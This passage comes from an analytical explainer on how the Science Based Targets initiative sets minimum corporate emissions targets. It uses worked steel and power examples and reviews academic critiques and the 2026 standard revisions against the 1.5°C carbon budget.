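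A company that sets an early net-zero date makes its near-term test harder. In the SBTi's example, the machinery business aims for net zero by 2040. If it aimed for 2050 instead, like the cement business, the company's minimum cut by 2030 would fall from 21.7% to 19%. Net-zero targets are optional in the new standard, so a cautious company has a reason not to set an early one.

The method also doesn't account for emissions before the base year. Suppose a company that emits 100 tonnes a year in 2025 should cut to 80 by 2030, but makes no cut. For its next target, it draws a new line from 100 tonnes in 2030 to zero in 2050. The new line is steeper and requires a 25% cut by 2035. But even if the company follows it, it will emit about 1,500 tonnes between 2025 and 2050, compared with 1,250 tonnes on the original line. SBTi (2025) acknowledged in an earlier draft that linear contraction isn't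 designed to keep a company's cumulative emissions within the pathway's carbon budget or to correct for past excess.

### The asset decarbonization plan

Emissions from heavy industry rarely fall in a straight line. A blast furnace can run for decades, and its emissions stay much the same until its owner closes, replaces or refits it. The asset decarbonization plan, which is new in the 2026 standard, lets a company base its target on a schedule for these changes. The company lists its plants and equipment, with each one's emissions and expected retirement date. The schedule must satisfy either a carbon budget or a set of milestones.

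The budget option resembles the global carbon budget on a small scale. The SBTi adds up the emissions that a sector's pathway allows from the base year to the net-zero year, and the company gets a share in proportion to its present emissions:

> Company budget = sector budget × (company's base-year emissions ÷ sector's base-year emissions)

Where there is no suitable sector pathway, the budget is the area under a straight line from base-year emissions to zero, which is half the base-year emissions times the number of years. Equipment that emits 250 tonnes in 2025 gets a budget of 3,125 tonnes up to 2050. The company can emit this amount at any pace, as long as its whole plan stays within the budget. For example, it could emit 250 tonnes a year for twelve and a half years and then stop.

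Under the milestone option, each plant must close or eliminate its emissions by the earliest of three dates: the end of its technical lifetime, the SBTi's deadline for that type of plant, and the company's net-zero year. The SBTi also sets a date after which companies may invest in new plants of that type only if those plants capture their emissions.

One of the SBTi's illustrative companies is a power distributor with four coal-fired and two gas-fired generators. It had already planned to close three of the coal generators in 2028, the fourth in 2037 and the gas generators in 2043. The example's deadlines are 2035 for coal and 2040 for gas, so the last three generators must close two or three years early. The company's target for 2030 is a cut of about 30%, almost all of it from closures it had already planned. The milestones do constrain the company before 2030, because it is not allowed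 to replace the old coal generators with new ones.

An illustrative steelmaker in the same draft has to cut almost nothing by 2030. It emits 8.2 million tonnes a year, mostly from three blast furnaces and the plants that serve them, none of which is due to close before 2033. The draft gives a minimum cut of 1.7% by 2030, but it omits 100,000 tonnes when it groups the plants. The figures listed for each plant give a cut of only about 0.4%.

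A straight line would have required a cut of about 20%. The steelmaker's early cut is smaller, but its later closures are much steeper. If the plants close on schedule between 2033 and 2040 and their replacements emit nothing, they will emit about 88 million tonnes from 2025 onwards, compared with the 100 million that a straight line to zero in 2050 would allow.

The result depends on the age of the plants. If every furnace could last until 2045, the 2040 deadline would let all of them run for another 15 years and emit 120 million tonnes, 20% more than the straight line allows. The milestone option has no cap on cumulative emissions, so it gives the most leeway to companies that have recently built long-lived polluting plants, whereas the budget option would not allow the extra emissions.

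The draft currently offers milestones only for power generation, though the SBTi intends to develop them for steel and other sectors. So a steelmaker that wanted to use an asset plan at launch would need the budget option.

Both options also delay much of the effort until after the five years the target covers. Companies that use an asset plan must publish a transition plan when they submit the target, and large ones must also set a long-term target. But the validator does not judge whether the transition plan is feasible, so it approves a 0.4% cut based on a promise to close furnaces in the 2030s.

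### Targets for electricity and suppliers

The two alignment methods measure a share instead of emissions. Linear alignment applies to the electricity a company buys. In the SBTi's example, a company gets 20% of its electricity from low-carbon sources in 2025 and must reach 100% in 2040. A straight line between the two gives a minimum of about 47% in 2030.

Index alignment applies to scope 3, the emissions of suppliers, customers and products. Every company must reach the pathway's value for the target year, wherever it starts. In the SBTi's example, 15% of a company's suppliers count as aligned with net zero in 2025, and the illustrative pathway requires 70% by 2030. A straight line from 15% to full alignment in 2050 would require only 32% by 2030. A company already at 75% would only need to stay at or above 70%.

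### Grandfathering and convergence

These formulas are also allocation rules. Linear contraction is a form of grandfathering, as the SBTi's 2025 draft acknowledged. Convergence moves companies towards a common standard, so a company's allowed emissions depend increasingly on what it produces and less on what it used to emit.

To see the difference, suppose three steelmakers each produce a million tonnes of steel in 2025 and grow by 10%, in line with the sector. The table shows how many million tonnes of CO2 each could emit in 2030 under three rules, using the sector pathway from the earlier example.

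| Intensity in 2025 | Linear contraction to zero in 2050 | SDA | Sector average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.43 |

Over the first five years, the SDA works much like grandfathering, even though it is known as a convergence method. The dirtiest company may still emit 3.8 times as much as the cleanest, compared with 4 times in 2025. The companies reach the same intensity only in the net-zero year, so part of the initial gap remains until then. The asset plan's budget option is also grandfathered, since it divides the sector's budget in proportion to present emissions.

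Grandfathering favours large emitters that do not expect to grow. They get the biggest allowances and can meet part of their targets by producing less. It is hard on companies that cut emissions early, because they must make the same percentage cut from a lower base after using up the cheap options. It is also hard on growing companies. A steelmaker that cuts total emissions by 20% while producing 20% more must reduce its emissions per tonne of steel by a third.

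Immediate convergence to the sector average would do the opposite: the cleanest steelmaker in the table could more than double its emissions, while the dirtiest would have to cut its own by almost 30% in five years. Owners of old blast furnaces would call that unfair or impossible, though their competitors with efficient plants could reply that grandfathering rewards companies for having polluted.

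The SDA is a compromise that gives companies credit for growth in the whole sector but almost none for taking customers from competitors. If the first steelmaker planned to double its output instead of growing by 20%, the emissions it could release in 2030 would rise only from 1.60 to 1.68 million tonnes, and the intensity it must reach would fall from 1.33 to 0.84. This protects the sector's budget, but a clean newcomer must become much cleaner still to expand, even when each tonne it sells replaces a dirtier one.

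The SBTi makes an exception for power companies whose emissions intensity is already very low. These companies may need to keep a few fossil-fuel plants running to guarantee supply, so the SDA could require cuts that are not feasible. Once a company's target falls below a certain threshold, it may follow a slower, straight-line path to the net-zero level.

None of the formulas accounts for a country's wealth or past emissions, so a large steelmaker in India and one in Germany with the same figures would get the same minimum from the same sector pathway. The standard does exempt many smaller companies, especially in poorer countries, from setting scope 3 targets.

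### What the validator decides

Comparing a pledge of 1.6 with a minimum of 1.33 takes no expertise. Most of the validator's work is to check that the company has used an acceptable formula and put the right things into it. The criteria from SBTi (2026) restrict several choices that a company could otherwise exploit:

- The base year must be the most recent one with complete data, so a company can't pick an old year with unusually high emissions. If the latest year is unrepresentative, it may choose another and must publish its reasons.
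- Near-term targets normally cover five years, although a company's first target may cover less.
- Scope 1 targets must cover all scope 1 emissions, so a company can't leave out its dirtiest plant.
- Each scope needs its own target, so a company can't hide growing furnace emissions behind purchases of clean electricity.
- The method and pathway must be ones that the SBTi accepts for the activity.

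Large companies must also have an independent party check their base-year emissions to at least "limited assurance", which is less thorough than a full audit. In late 2025, the SBTi tested its draft criteria in mock validations of 52 companies, using real data, according to its *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026).

A company passes if the inputs are in order and its pledge is at least as strong as the minimum. A validated target therefore shows that the company has satisfied one of several permitted formulas. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) of the NewClimate Institute, a climate policy research organisation, argue that there are too many of these formulas. They expect similar companies in the same sector to get the same approval for targets that outsiders will struggle to compare. Their main concern is Scope 3, where a company can choose between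 cutting total emissions, raising the share of suppliers or customers on a net-zero course, and setting separate targets for particular activities. They know of little evidence that targets for suppliers and customers work. In some circumstances, a company can also leave the emissions from using its products out of its near-term targets.

The fast-fashion company Shein received 1.5°C validations under the previous version of the standard, which put it in the same category as H&M Group. Hans and Mooldijk think the two companies' climate strategies differ substantially in integrity. They conclude that validation may fail to distinguish ambitious targets from those that only just meet the requirements.

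That is a fair criticism of the label, but any pass/fail test treats a company that barely passes like one that passes easily. The greater difficulty is that different methods can set very different minimums for the same five years, such as the steelmaker's 0.4% and 20%. The method that gives 0.4% isn't necessarily laxer, because that plan emits less in the long run if the company carries it out. Hans and Mooldijk themselves favour asset plans over straight lines that ignore differences between sectors. Outsiders need to know which method a company used as well as whether it passed, and the standard requires companies to publish the method, base year and target value.

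### Rating companies that have not applied

The SBTi can judge only companies that submit a target, but the Transition Pathway Initiative, which a group of large investors launched in 2017, assesses companies without an application. Researchers at the London School of Economics use the published emissions and targets of companies in high-emitting sectors to calculate their implied future emissions intensity, then compare it with benchmarks for the sector. The benchmarks represent different climate outcomes, such as limiting warming to 1.5°C or meeting governments' pledges. Krabbe and colleagues had already suggested that investors and policymakers could use the SDA as a benchmark for tracking companies.

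Comparing companies directly with the sector's pathway can give a different result from the SBTi's formula. In the steel example, the 2030 benchmark would be 1.3 for every company. The steelmaker's pledge of 1.6 would fail both tests. A pledge of 1.33 would satisfy the formula but narrowly miss the benchmark, because the formula allows for the company's high starting emissions. A steelmaker that already emits 0.5 would be well below the 2030 benchmark without making any pledge.

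An investor checking which companies are compatible with a climate goal may prefer the common benchmark, while a company that wants a demanding but achievable target will probably find the SDA more useful. The investors' initiative can also assess oil and gas producers, whose targets the SBTi does not yet validate, and companies that avoid the SBTi because they expect to fail. But the initiative relies on what companies choose to publish, and because companies don't apply to it, it can rate them poorly but can't reject an application.

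## Do validated company targets add up to the global budget?

The SBTi can approve a company's target without knowing what other companies have pledged, so every target could meet the minimum and the total could still exceed the carbon budget. Some researchers have tested this by applying the target-setting formulas to imaginary companies that represent the world economy. Others have compared real companies with their share of a budget. In both kinds of test, the totals usually don't match the budget.

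### Seven formulas and eight imaginary companies

Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews (2021), in *From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments*, compared seven methods for setting corporate targets. They built a simplified world economy of eight typical companies and gave each one a target under every method. They then compared the total emissions the targets would allow over time with the total allowed in a global scenario. They also tried mixtures of methods.

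The totals tended to either exceed the budget or fall short of it. For some methods, the size and direction of the error depended on the shape of the global pathway or on how characteristics such as growth varied among the companies.

As the earlier comparison showed, paths that all reach zero in 2050 can produce different total emissions. If the global pathway halves emissions by 2030 but every company cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero, the total is 630 Gt of CO2 instead of about 525 Gt.

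Letting companies choose their method creates a further problem. *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?*, a review of 17 studies by Bjørn, Tilsted and colleagues (2022), finds that the world substantially overshoots its allowable emissions if every company picks the method that gives it the easiest target. This can happen even when each method would preserve the budget if everyone used it. Suppose a sector has two steelmakers that each produce a million tonnes of steel in 2025 and grow by 10%. One initially emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the other 1.6. The table shows how many million tonnes of CO2 each company could emit in 2030 under the same sector pathway as the earlier steel examples.

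| | SDA | Sector average for everyone | Each picks the easier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirtier steelmaker | 1.59 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| Cleaner steelmaker | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Total | 2.86 | 2.86 | 3.02 |

Either rule keeps the sector within its 2.86 million tonnes if every company uses it, but if companies choose freely between the two, the sector exceeds that amount by more than 5%. The SBTi used to advise companies to pick the method that cut emissions most, but outsiders could not check whether they did, because companies did not have to disclose their method. The 2026 standard requires them to disclose it.

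### The SBTi's rebuttal

The SBTi responded in Chang, Farsan and colleagues' *Comment on 'From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments'* (2022). Their main objection was that the study had tested the wrong formula for the absolute contraction approach, in which every company cuts emissions by the same percentage. The vast majority of companies choose this approach, a forerunner of linear contraction, according to SBTi's *Understand the methods for science-based climate action*.

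The critics, Bjørn and colleagues, accepted in their *Reply to Comment on 'From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments'* (2022) that the SBTi applied the method only to the years 2020–2035, with a minimum annual cut that it derived from a group of scenarios. They added that this had not been clear, since the SBTi's 2020 manual also encouraged targets up to 2050.

For 1.5°C, the SBTi required an annual cut of 4.2% of base-year emissions. If the whole world had started at 42 Gt in 2020 and kept cutting at that rate, it would have reached zero in late 2043 and emitted about 500 Gt, which was the IPCC's budget at the time. So the method could have fitted the budget, provided everyone started in 2020 and kept cutting after 2035.

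The two sides also disagreed about growth. Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews had found that some methods that give larger shares to companies with faster economic growth were better at preserving the budget. Chang and colleagues objected that such methods can contradict published scenarios. In many scenarios, the power sector grows faster than other sectors and also cuts its emissions faster, whereas a rule that rewards growth would let it cut more slowly. Bjørn and colleagues replied that this pattern arises largely because the models minimise cost, which is itself a value judgement. They also pointed out that the SDA rewards growth in physical output and can even let a fast-growing company increase its emissions.

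Chang and colleagues also objected that the study was framed as a general evaluation but relied almost entirely on one characteristic. The SBTi's critics conceded that their study's title might mislead, but said they had tested budgets because the SBTi had made claims about them. In 2018 the SBTi said on its website that its two main methods were the most robust for conserving the 2°C budget. It published no analysis to support this and later removed the text.

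The rebuttal weakens the result for absolute contraction, but it doesn't address the problem of free choice or show that the targets SBTi has approved add up to the global budget. SBTi's *Scope 1 and 2 Workshop Planning Support* (2024) acknowledged that studies of the methods had reached "divergent conclusions", which it attributed to researchers using different criteria. The evidence of overshoot is also limited. The 2022 review found only one study that supported the concern, a theoretical one.

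### Starting everyone in the same year

The 500 Gt calculation assumes that everyone starts cutting in 2020. If the world had emitted 42 Gt a year until the end of 2025 and then begun to cut by 4.2% a year, the total from 2020 would be about 750 Gt, even though each company could truthfully report that it was cutting at the required rate.

Rekker, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring corporate Paris Compliance using a strict science-based approach*, set out rules to prevent this.

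| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The pathway must be consistent with the Paris goals | Meeting a target that is too weak for everyone |
| All companies start from the same year, 2015 or earlier, and it must match the pathway | Leaving out emissions between the pathway's start and the company's |
| Replace forecasts of output or market share with actual figures | Getting a larger share through a wrong forecast |
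| After missing a year's cuts, make up the excess later | Starting again from a higher level |
| After a merger, treat the companies as one since the base year | Losing past emissions in a reorganisation |
| Give new companies a defined route, such as five years to establish themselves before a steady decline to net zero | Leaving them without any target |

They also consider it desirable, but not essential, for companies in richer countries to cut faster.

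The company in the earlier example emits 100 tonnes a year and makes no cuts between 2025 and 2030. Linear contraction would then let it emit 1,500 tonnes by 2050 instead of the original 1,250. Under Rekker and colleagues' rule, it would have to make up for its excess emissions. It would have only 750 tonnes left in 2030, so its emissions, falling in a straight line, would have to reach zero by 2045.

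Rekker and colleagues applied their rules to ten large Australian electricity companies and ten cement makers from various countries. They used the SDA with a 2014 base year and an IEA pathway that offers a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C. By 2021, nine of the ten electricity companies and all ten cement makers had emitted more than their share. The exception was Engie, which closed its Australian coal plants at the start of 2017. Those plants had supplied more than 70% of its Australian generation in 2016.

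AGL, the largest of the electricity companies, had emitted 20% more than its share since 2014. Even if it replaced each fossil-fuel plant with clean generation on the plant's announced closing date, it would use up its whole budget by 2030 and reach 144% of it by 2050. To stay within the budget, AGL would have had to decarbonise 1.77 times as fast from 2022 as if it had followed its pathway from the start, or 4.14 times as fast if it waited until 2027.

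These findings measure past emissions, so they don't show whether the companies' targets were adequate. The researchers chose companies for their size, whether or not they had validated targets. The method is also unsuitable for some companies. Hydro Tasmania is such a clean generator that the method would have given it a negative budget and required it to remove CO2 it had never emitted, so the researchers left it out.

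Companies with validated targets seem to do better. Their combined scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 25% between 2015 and 2019, according to SBTi figures cited in a review by Bjørn and colleagues. That is faster than the absolute contraction method required, but it is unclear how much of the fall the targets caused.

SBTi's *Response to Nature Communications paper* (2022) welcomed Rekker and colleagues' principles but rejected a fixed base year as impractical. Most companies had no reliable emissions data for 2015, and many have since merged or sold parts of their business. It also warned that an early base year can let a company count old cuts and promise little more. By the end of 2020, companies had already met 6% of the targets the SBTi approved that year, which gives this concern some support. The SBTi also preferred to review targets every five years because annual reviews would cost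 too much.

The practical objections are reasonable, but a recent base year makes the budget harder to keep. With a common early start, a company that cut early gets an extra allowance for later, while one that delayed has excess emissions to make up for. Starting from today's emissions removes both the allowance and the obligation to catch up. Since 19 of the 20 companies in Rekker and colleagues' sample had excess emissions to make up for, removing that obligation would allow far more emissions than removing the allowance would prevent.

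### Room for new companies

Even if the SBTi solved these problems and existing companies' shares added up exactly to the budget, a company founded next year would have no share left. Robiou du Pont, Rogelj and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Corporate emissions targets and the neglect of future innovators*. The formulas divide future emissions in proportion to present ones, which presupposes that today's companies will keep their place in the market. A solar panel maker may need to increase its own emissions for some years while its products help others cut theirs, but under these formulas its growth looks like a failure.

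The steel example shows how this can protect established companies. The first steelmaker in the previous section could emit 1.60 million tonnes of CO2 in 2030 while producing 1.2 million tonnes of steel. Suppose a newcomer that emits only 0.5 tonnes per tonne of steel takes 200,000 tonnes of the steelmaker's sales. If the steelmaker's target is for total emissions, it can then emit 1.6 tonnes per tonne of steel and still meet the target, although the validator would have rejected that intensity as too weak. The newcomer has no allowance for its 0.1 million tonnes of CO2, even though it is much cleaner. The NewClimate Institute (2025) similarly criticises targets for total emissions because they can favour shrinking companies whatever progress they have made.

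With an intensity target, the steelmaker would still have to reach 1.33, and total emissions would fall as the newcomer took its customers. But if demand for steel grew faster than the pathway assumed, every company could meet its intensity target while the sector exceeded its budget. Robiou du Pont and colleagues describe this dilemma as being "caught between a rock and a hard place". Designing a formula that avoided both problems would require knowing in advance exactly which companies will exist and how much they will sell.

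They conclude that governments should limit emissions across the whole market, for example through carbon prices or tradable permits, and that no company should call itself 1.5°C-aligned because of an emissions target alone. A market-wide cap has the advantage that a newcomer can buy permits from a company that no longer needs them. The SBTi's targets have no equivalent. One could reserve part of the budget for new companies, but someone would have to decide how much, and every existing company's target would become stricter.

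### One tonne in several accounts

Company emissions can be added up and compared with a global budget only if each tonne is counted once. Scope 1 comes close because it assigns each tonne that companies emit directly to one company, though it leaves out emissions from households' own cars and boilers. Scopes 2 and 3 count many of the same tonnes again by design.

Double counting matters less for percentage cuts than for totals in tonnes. In the GHG Protocol's example, a power generator's emissions are also counted by the user, maker and retailer of an electrical appliance. If the generator halves its emissions, all four companies can report a 50% cut in that part of their accounts. The tonnes they report would add up to four times the real total, but the percentage would be correct.

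The problem becomes serious at net zero, because the SBTi's definition requires a company to neutralise its remaining emissions in all three scopes by removing CO2 from the air. If the generator still emits one tonne, the four companies must together remove four tonnes.

*Corporate net-zero* (Dufour, Möllersten and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if every company in the world adopted and achieved such targets, the removals they would need by 2050 would be several times the remaining emissions. The paper calls this level of removals unrealistic and unsustainable. It also presents a case study of 303 EU companies with SBTi net-zero commitments.

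Unlike the other errors, this one makes the targets too strict on paper. If every company met its net-zero target, global emissions would fall well below zero, whereas in the pathways behind the targets, global removals only have to balance remaining emissions. In practice, companies would compete for the same scarce land, energy and storage sites, and many would probably miss their targets. The SBTi could fix this by making one company responsible for removing each tonne or by dividing the responsibility along the value chain, but either would require another allocation rule.

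Companies can also report cuts that never happened. They can buy renewable energy certificates to lower their reported scope 2 emissions, but Bjørn and colleagues cite evidence that these purchases often lead to no additional renewable generation. The reported cuts would then add up to more than the actual cuts, even without double counting.

### Poorer countries and the choice of benchmark

Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues argue in *Science-based targets miss the mark* (2024) that global benchmarks are unfair to companies in poorer countries and too easy for those in rich ones. The models behind the benchmarks minimise cost without accounting for who should pay. In June 2024, almost 90% of the companies with SBTi-validated 1.5°C targets were in advanced economies, and less than 1% were in Africa.

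The objection also concerns the budget, because if companies in rich countries cut emissions at the average rate and those in poor countries can't, total cuts will fall short of what the average was supposed to achieve. Reisinger and colleagues therefore think a target set at the global average rate is insufficient for a wealthy company.

One possible remedy is to judge companies against their own country's plans. Rose, Rekker and colleagues tested this in *Assessing corporate emissions reduction targets against national transition plans*, using the targets of 65 power companies in 19 countries. They used the SDA to give each company a carbon budget under three benchmarks: the government's own plan for the power sector, a national pathway consistent with 1.5°C, and the IEA's global net-zero pathway. The table shows the percentage of its budget that each group of companies would use if they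 met their targets.

| Power companies in | National plan | National 1.5°C pathway | Global 1.5°C pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 99% | 82% | 52% |
| Spain | 171% | 98% | 63% |
| France | 73% | 102% | 144% |
| Poland | 87% | 175% | 148% |
| India | 129% | 163% | 179% |
| Indonesia | 100% | 847% | 398% |
| Australia | 228% | 435% | 198% |

The choice of benchmark can change whether companies pass. Spanish companies fail against their government's plan but pass both 1.5°C tests, while Polish companies do the opposite. Across all 65 companies, the targets would use 172% of their combined global budget. That figure is probably the most direct answer to whether real targets add up, at least for the power sector, but the sample covers only about 14% of the sector's emissions and was not limited to companies with validated targets.

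The results complicate the case for national benchmarks. The national 1.5°C pathway is only slightly easier to meet than the global one for Indian companies, and much harder for Indonesian companies. Those national pathways come from dividing up a global scenario, so they reflect local conditions but are not necessarily fair. The only lenient benchmark is Indonesia's own government plan, but governments' plans together fall short of the Paris goal. Rose and colleagues warn that using these plans as the standard could make weak targets look acceptable, and recommend combining national and global benchmarks.

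The allocation rule can matter as much as the pathway. Under the national plan, the Canadian utility SaskPower would use 330% of its budget with the SDA, but 14,115% if it had to match the sector average from the start. In Japan, J-Power scores better than Kansai Electric Power on the global benchmark even though its emissions intensity is higher throughout the period, because the SDA allows more emissions per unit of electricity to a company that starts with a higher intensity.

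A fairer benchmark could still respect a global budget, so the obstacle is agreeing on how to divide it. Rekker and colleagues' 2022 comparison included a method from the Center for Sustainable Organizations that requires much faster cuts from companies in developed countries and still met both of the comparison's necessary conditions.

### How many methods should a benchmark allow?

Reisinger and colleagues want to replace narrow rules with a wider set of options. Each company would have to disclose its strategy and justify it given its circumstances, and outsiders would scrutinise both the strategy and the justification. They admit that companies might choose whatever suits them, but prefer that risk to rules they believe will fall short from the outset. Robiou du Pont and colleagues would judge companies on a range of indicators, including lobbying and whether their products are useful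 for the transition, with assessors whom the companies don't pay.

Rekker, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Balancing simplicity and complexity through corporate emissions benchmarking*, reply that such flexibility would invite greenwashing. They say a company could point to future innovations that nobody can verify, much as companies have done with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Instead of a single formula, they propose "structured pluralism", in which companies choose from a few scientifically validated methods, disclose and justify their choice, and always preserve the carbon budget. They criticise the SBTi for not making clear how its targets preserve the budget. Bjørn is among the co-authors, several of whom have advised the SBTi, and Rekker and Axelsson are helping to develop a competing net-zero standard at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

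Rekker and colleagues are right that a company's account of its own circumstances can't replace a number that outsiders can check. But their compromise also needs somebody to add up the companies' shares and reduce them all whenever the total exceeds the budget. As the two steelmakers showed, this can happen when companies choose between methods, even if each method would preserve the budget on its own. Rekker and colleagues call for regular reviews as the budget shrinks, but don't describe how to make this correction.

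Until one exists, a validated target establishes only that, if the company meets it, its emissions will be no higher than a particular formula allows for a given pathway and starting year. That is much more than a company's own assurance, but it doesn't establish that the formula is fair, that other companies' targets leave room for this one, or that the world will stay below 1.5°C. XRB, New Zealand's reporting standards board, notes that there is no universally accepted way to determine one organisation's part in meeting that limit.

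A failing verdict can be more conclusive, because a target may be too weak under every reasonable rule. Together, the Australian power companies' targets allow more emissions than any of Rose and colleagues' three budgets, so they fail whether one prefers a national or a global benchmark. But an investor would have to decide which benchmark to trust before calling the Spanish power companies' targets sufficient.

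## What happened to the company test as the 1.5°C budget ran out?

The SBTi used to require companies that joined late to cut emissions faster, so that they would end the decade at the same level as those that had started in 2020. It dropped this requirement in two steps, in April and June 2026. For some companies, the minimum cut by 2030 fell by half.

### The rule until April

Under the old general-purpose rules, companies had to cut their scope 1 and 2 emissions by at least 4.2% a year between 2020 and 2030, according to Trellis' *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026). That adds up to 42% over the decade. A company with a later base year had less time to make the same cut, so it needed 8.4% a year from 2025 or 10.5% a year from 2026. By the same calculation, a company starting from 2028 would have needed 21% a year.

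Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes a year and makes no cuts until 2025. The old rule would have required it to reach 58 tonnes a year by 2030, the same level as a company that began cutting in 2020. The late starter would still have emitted about 105 tonnes more over the decade. So the rule made latecomers catch up with the pathway, but it did not require the compensation for excess emissions that Rekker and colleagues had proposed.

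### Version 1.3.1

On 14 April, the SBTi replaced the 2030 deadline with the company's net-zero year. The method appendix from SBTi (2026) spreads a 90% cut in scope 1 emissions over the years left until 2050 and a 100% cut in scope 2 emissions over the years left until 2040. A company that plans to reach net zero earlier has to cut faster. The combined rate depends on the company's mix of the two scopes, but it must be at least 4.2% a year.

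For a company with a 2025 base year, the minimum changed as follows.

| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Old cut by 2030 | New annual cut | New cut by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scope 1 | 42% | 4.2% | 21% |
| Half scope 1, half scope 2 | 42% | 5.13% | 26% |
| All scope 2 | 42% | 6.67% | 33% |

Trellis, citing sustainability consultants, reports a fall from 42% to 21%. By the appendix's formula, that is correct only for companies with less than about a fifth of these emissions in scope 2. The minimum for scope 3 fell from more than 20% to around 15%.

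The SBTi explains that the old rates "far exceeded" what was technically feasible or consistent with reaching net zero by 2050. It says it assumes clean electricity by 2040 to avoid higher cumulative emissions. This prevents an increase for some companies. A company that emits 100 tonnes in 2025, half of it in scope 2, would emit about 1,075 tonnes in total under the old rule followed by a straight line to a 90% cut in 2050. It would emit about 1,060 tonnes under the new rule. But if all its emissions were in scope 1, the new total would be about 1,340 tonnes, a quarter more than under the old rule.

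The version history in the SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026) lists the April change as a "non-substantive revision". When the SBTi used that term for an earlier update, it explained in *What's new* (2025) that such revisions do not alter the level of ambition or significantly change how companies set targets. Halving a steelmaker's minimum cut for 2030 does not seem to fit that description.

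The SBTi emailed companies that were waiting to have their targets validated, but made no wider announcement until 29 April. Trellis reports that the SBTi gave no advance warning and that companies could not apply the new rule retrospectively. A company that had just persuaded its board to accept a 42% target had to keep it, while a competitor that had waited a few weeks could set a target half as large.

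### Version 2.0

The second version of the standard, which the SBTi published on 11 June, replaces the 4.2% floor for general operations with linear contraction, a straight line from a company's latest emissions to zero. From a 2025 base year, that means cutting 4% a year, or 20% by 2030, however much the company emitted before 2025.

When a company's five years are up, it is judged only on its emissions in the final year. Suppose one company cuts steadily from 100 tonnes in 2025 to 80 in 2030, and another stays at 100 until 2029 and drops to 80 in the last year. Both meet their targets, although the first emits 440 tonnes from 2026 to 2030 and the second emits 480. Both then start their next line from 80.

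Companies also pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis. The SBTi expects them to use every means within their control, disclose any obstacles and explain how they are addressing them. A company that does this can miss its target and still set a new one. The SBTi plans to add minimum progress criteria for companies that want to continue after their first cycle, but it left these to a later manual, so it is not yet clear how far a company can miss its target and remain in the scheme.

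The SBTi's main safeguard is that missing a target makes the next one steeper. The SBTi describes the new base year as "a continuation, not a reset". The table extends the earlier example of a company that emits 100 tonnes a year and delays its cuts. Here the delay lasts up to four cycles, after which the company follows the line to zero in 2050.

| Year in which cuts begin | Required cut over the next five years | Total emissions, 2025–2050 |
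|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 1,250 tonnes |
| 2030 | 25% | 1,500 tonnes |
| 2035 | 33% | 1,750 tonnes |
| 2040 | 50% | 2,000 tonnes |
| 2045 | 100% | 2,250 tonnes |

The required cuts get steeper, but each missed cycle still adds 250 tonnes, which amounts to resetting the carbon budget. The table also suggests that the problem the SBTi solved in April will come back. The old rule became unworkable because companies kept joining as its 2030 deadline approached, and a 2050 deadline will have the same effect on companies that are late in the 2040s.

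In other respects version 2.0 is stricter. It adds the end-of-cycle assessment, the independent checks on large companies' figures and the separate targets for scopes 1 and 2. Large companies must also cover every category that makes up at least 5% of their scope 3 emissions, apart from some permitted exclusions. The old rule required them to cover only two-thirds of their total scope 3 emissions. The SBTi now checks more thoroughly whether companies meet its standard, but the minimum it requires is less demanding for many of them.

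Both versions will be in use for a while. Companies can set targets under version 1.3.1 until the end of January 2028, according to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), though the deadline in the standard itself is the end of 2027.

### What a straight line to 2050 adds up to

If every emitter in the world followed the new line, CO2 emissions would fall from about 42 Gt in 2025 to zero in 2050. The total is half of 42 times 25, or 525 Gt. That is four times the 130 Gt that remained for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. (The line starts in mid-2025 and the 130 Gt budget at the beginning of 2026. Leaving out the first half-year gives just over 500 Gt, which is still about four times the budget.)

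The next table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming that everyone starts cutting in 2025 and cuts the same amount each year until emissions reach zero.

| Annual cut, as a share of 2025 emissions | Zero in | Total CO2 | Even chance of staying below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 2031 | 126 Gt | 1.5°C |
| 8.4%, the old rule for a 2025 base year | 2037 | 250 Gt | Just under 1.6°C |
| 4.2%, the floor in version 1.3.1 | 2049 | 500 Gt | 1.7°C |
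| 4%, version 2.0 | 2050 | 525 Gt | Just over 1.7°C |

The old rule did not fit the 1.5°C budget either. If everyone had begun cutting by 8.4% a year in 2025, the world would have used up the remaining 130 Gt before the end of 2029. The April change moved the minimum from one that roughly fits 1.6°C to one that roughly fits 1.7°C. For a two-in-three chance of staying within the limit, instead of an even chance, 525 Gt fits about 1.8°C.

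A total of about 500 Gt fitted the 1.5°C budget in 2020. It now fits 1.7°C because the budget has shrunk since then.

The 525 Gt total is not a forecast, because it assumes that every emitter follows the rule. Many emitters have no target and will cut more slowly or not at all. Power companies may reach zero well before 2050, which would lower the total. The budgets could also be about 200 Gt higher or lower, depending on cuts in other pollutants. That would move the matching limit by about a tenth of a degree, but 525 Gt would still exceed the budget for 1.5°C.

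The SBTi itself notes that aligning a company's target with a net-zero pathway does not guarantee that the target is sufficient to produce net zero across the economy. The calculation raises a different problem, because it assumes that every company adopts the minimum and meets it.

Removing CO2 from the air could eventually bring temperatures back down. To return to the 1.5°C budget after emitting 525 Gt, the world would have to remove nearly 400 Gt, more than nine years of current emissions. According to Hans and Mooldijk's summary of the new standard, large companies will have to support removals equal to at least 1% of their emissions in all three scopes from 2035. If that 1% applied to all the CO2 the world emits after 2035 on the straight line, it would come to about 2 Gt. Double counting across scopes might make this several times larger. Companies with net-zero targets must also neutralise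 whatever they still emit at the end, but this only stops the total from growing and doesn't remove the excess.

### UNEP gives up on staying below 1.5°C

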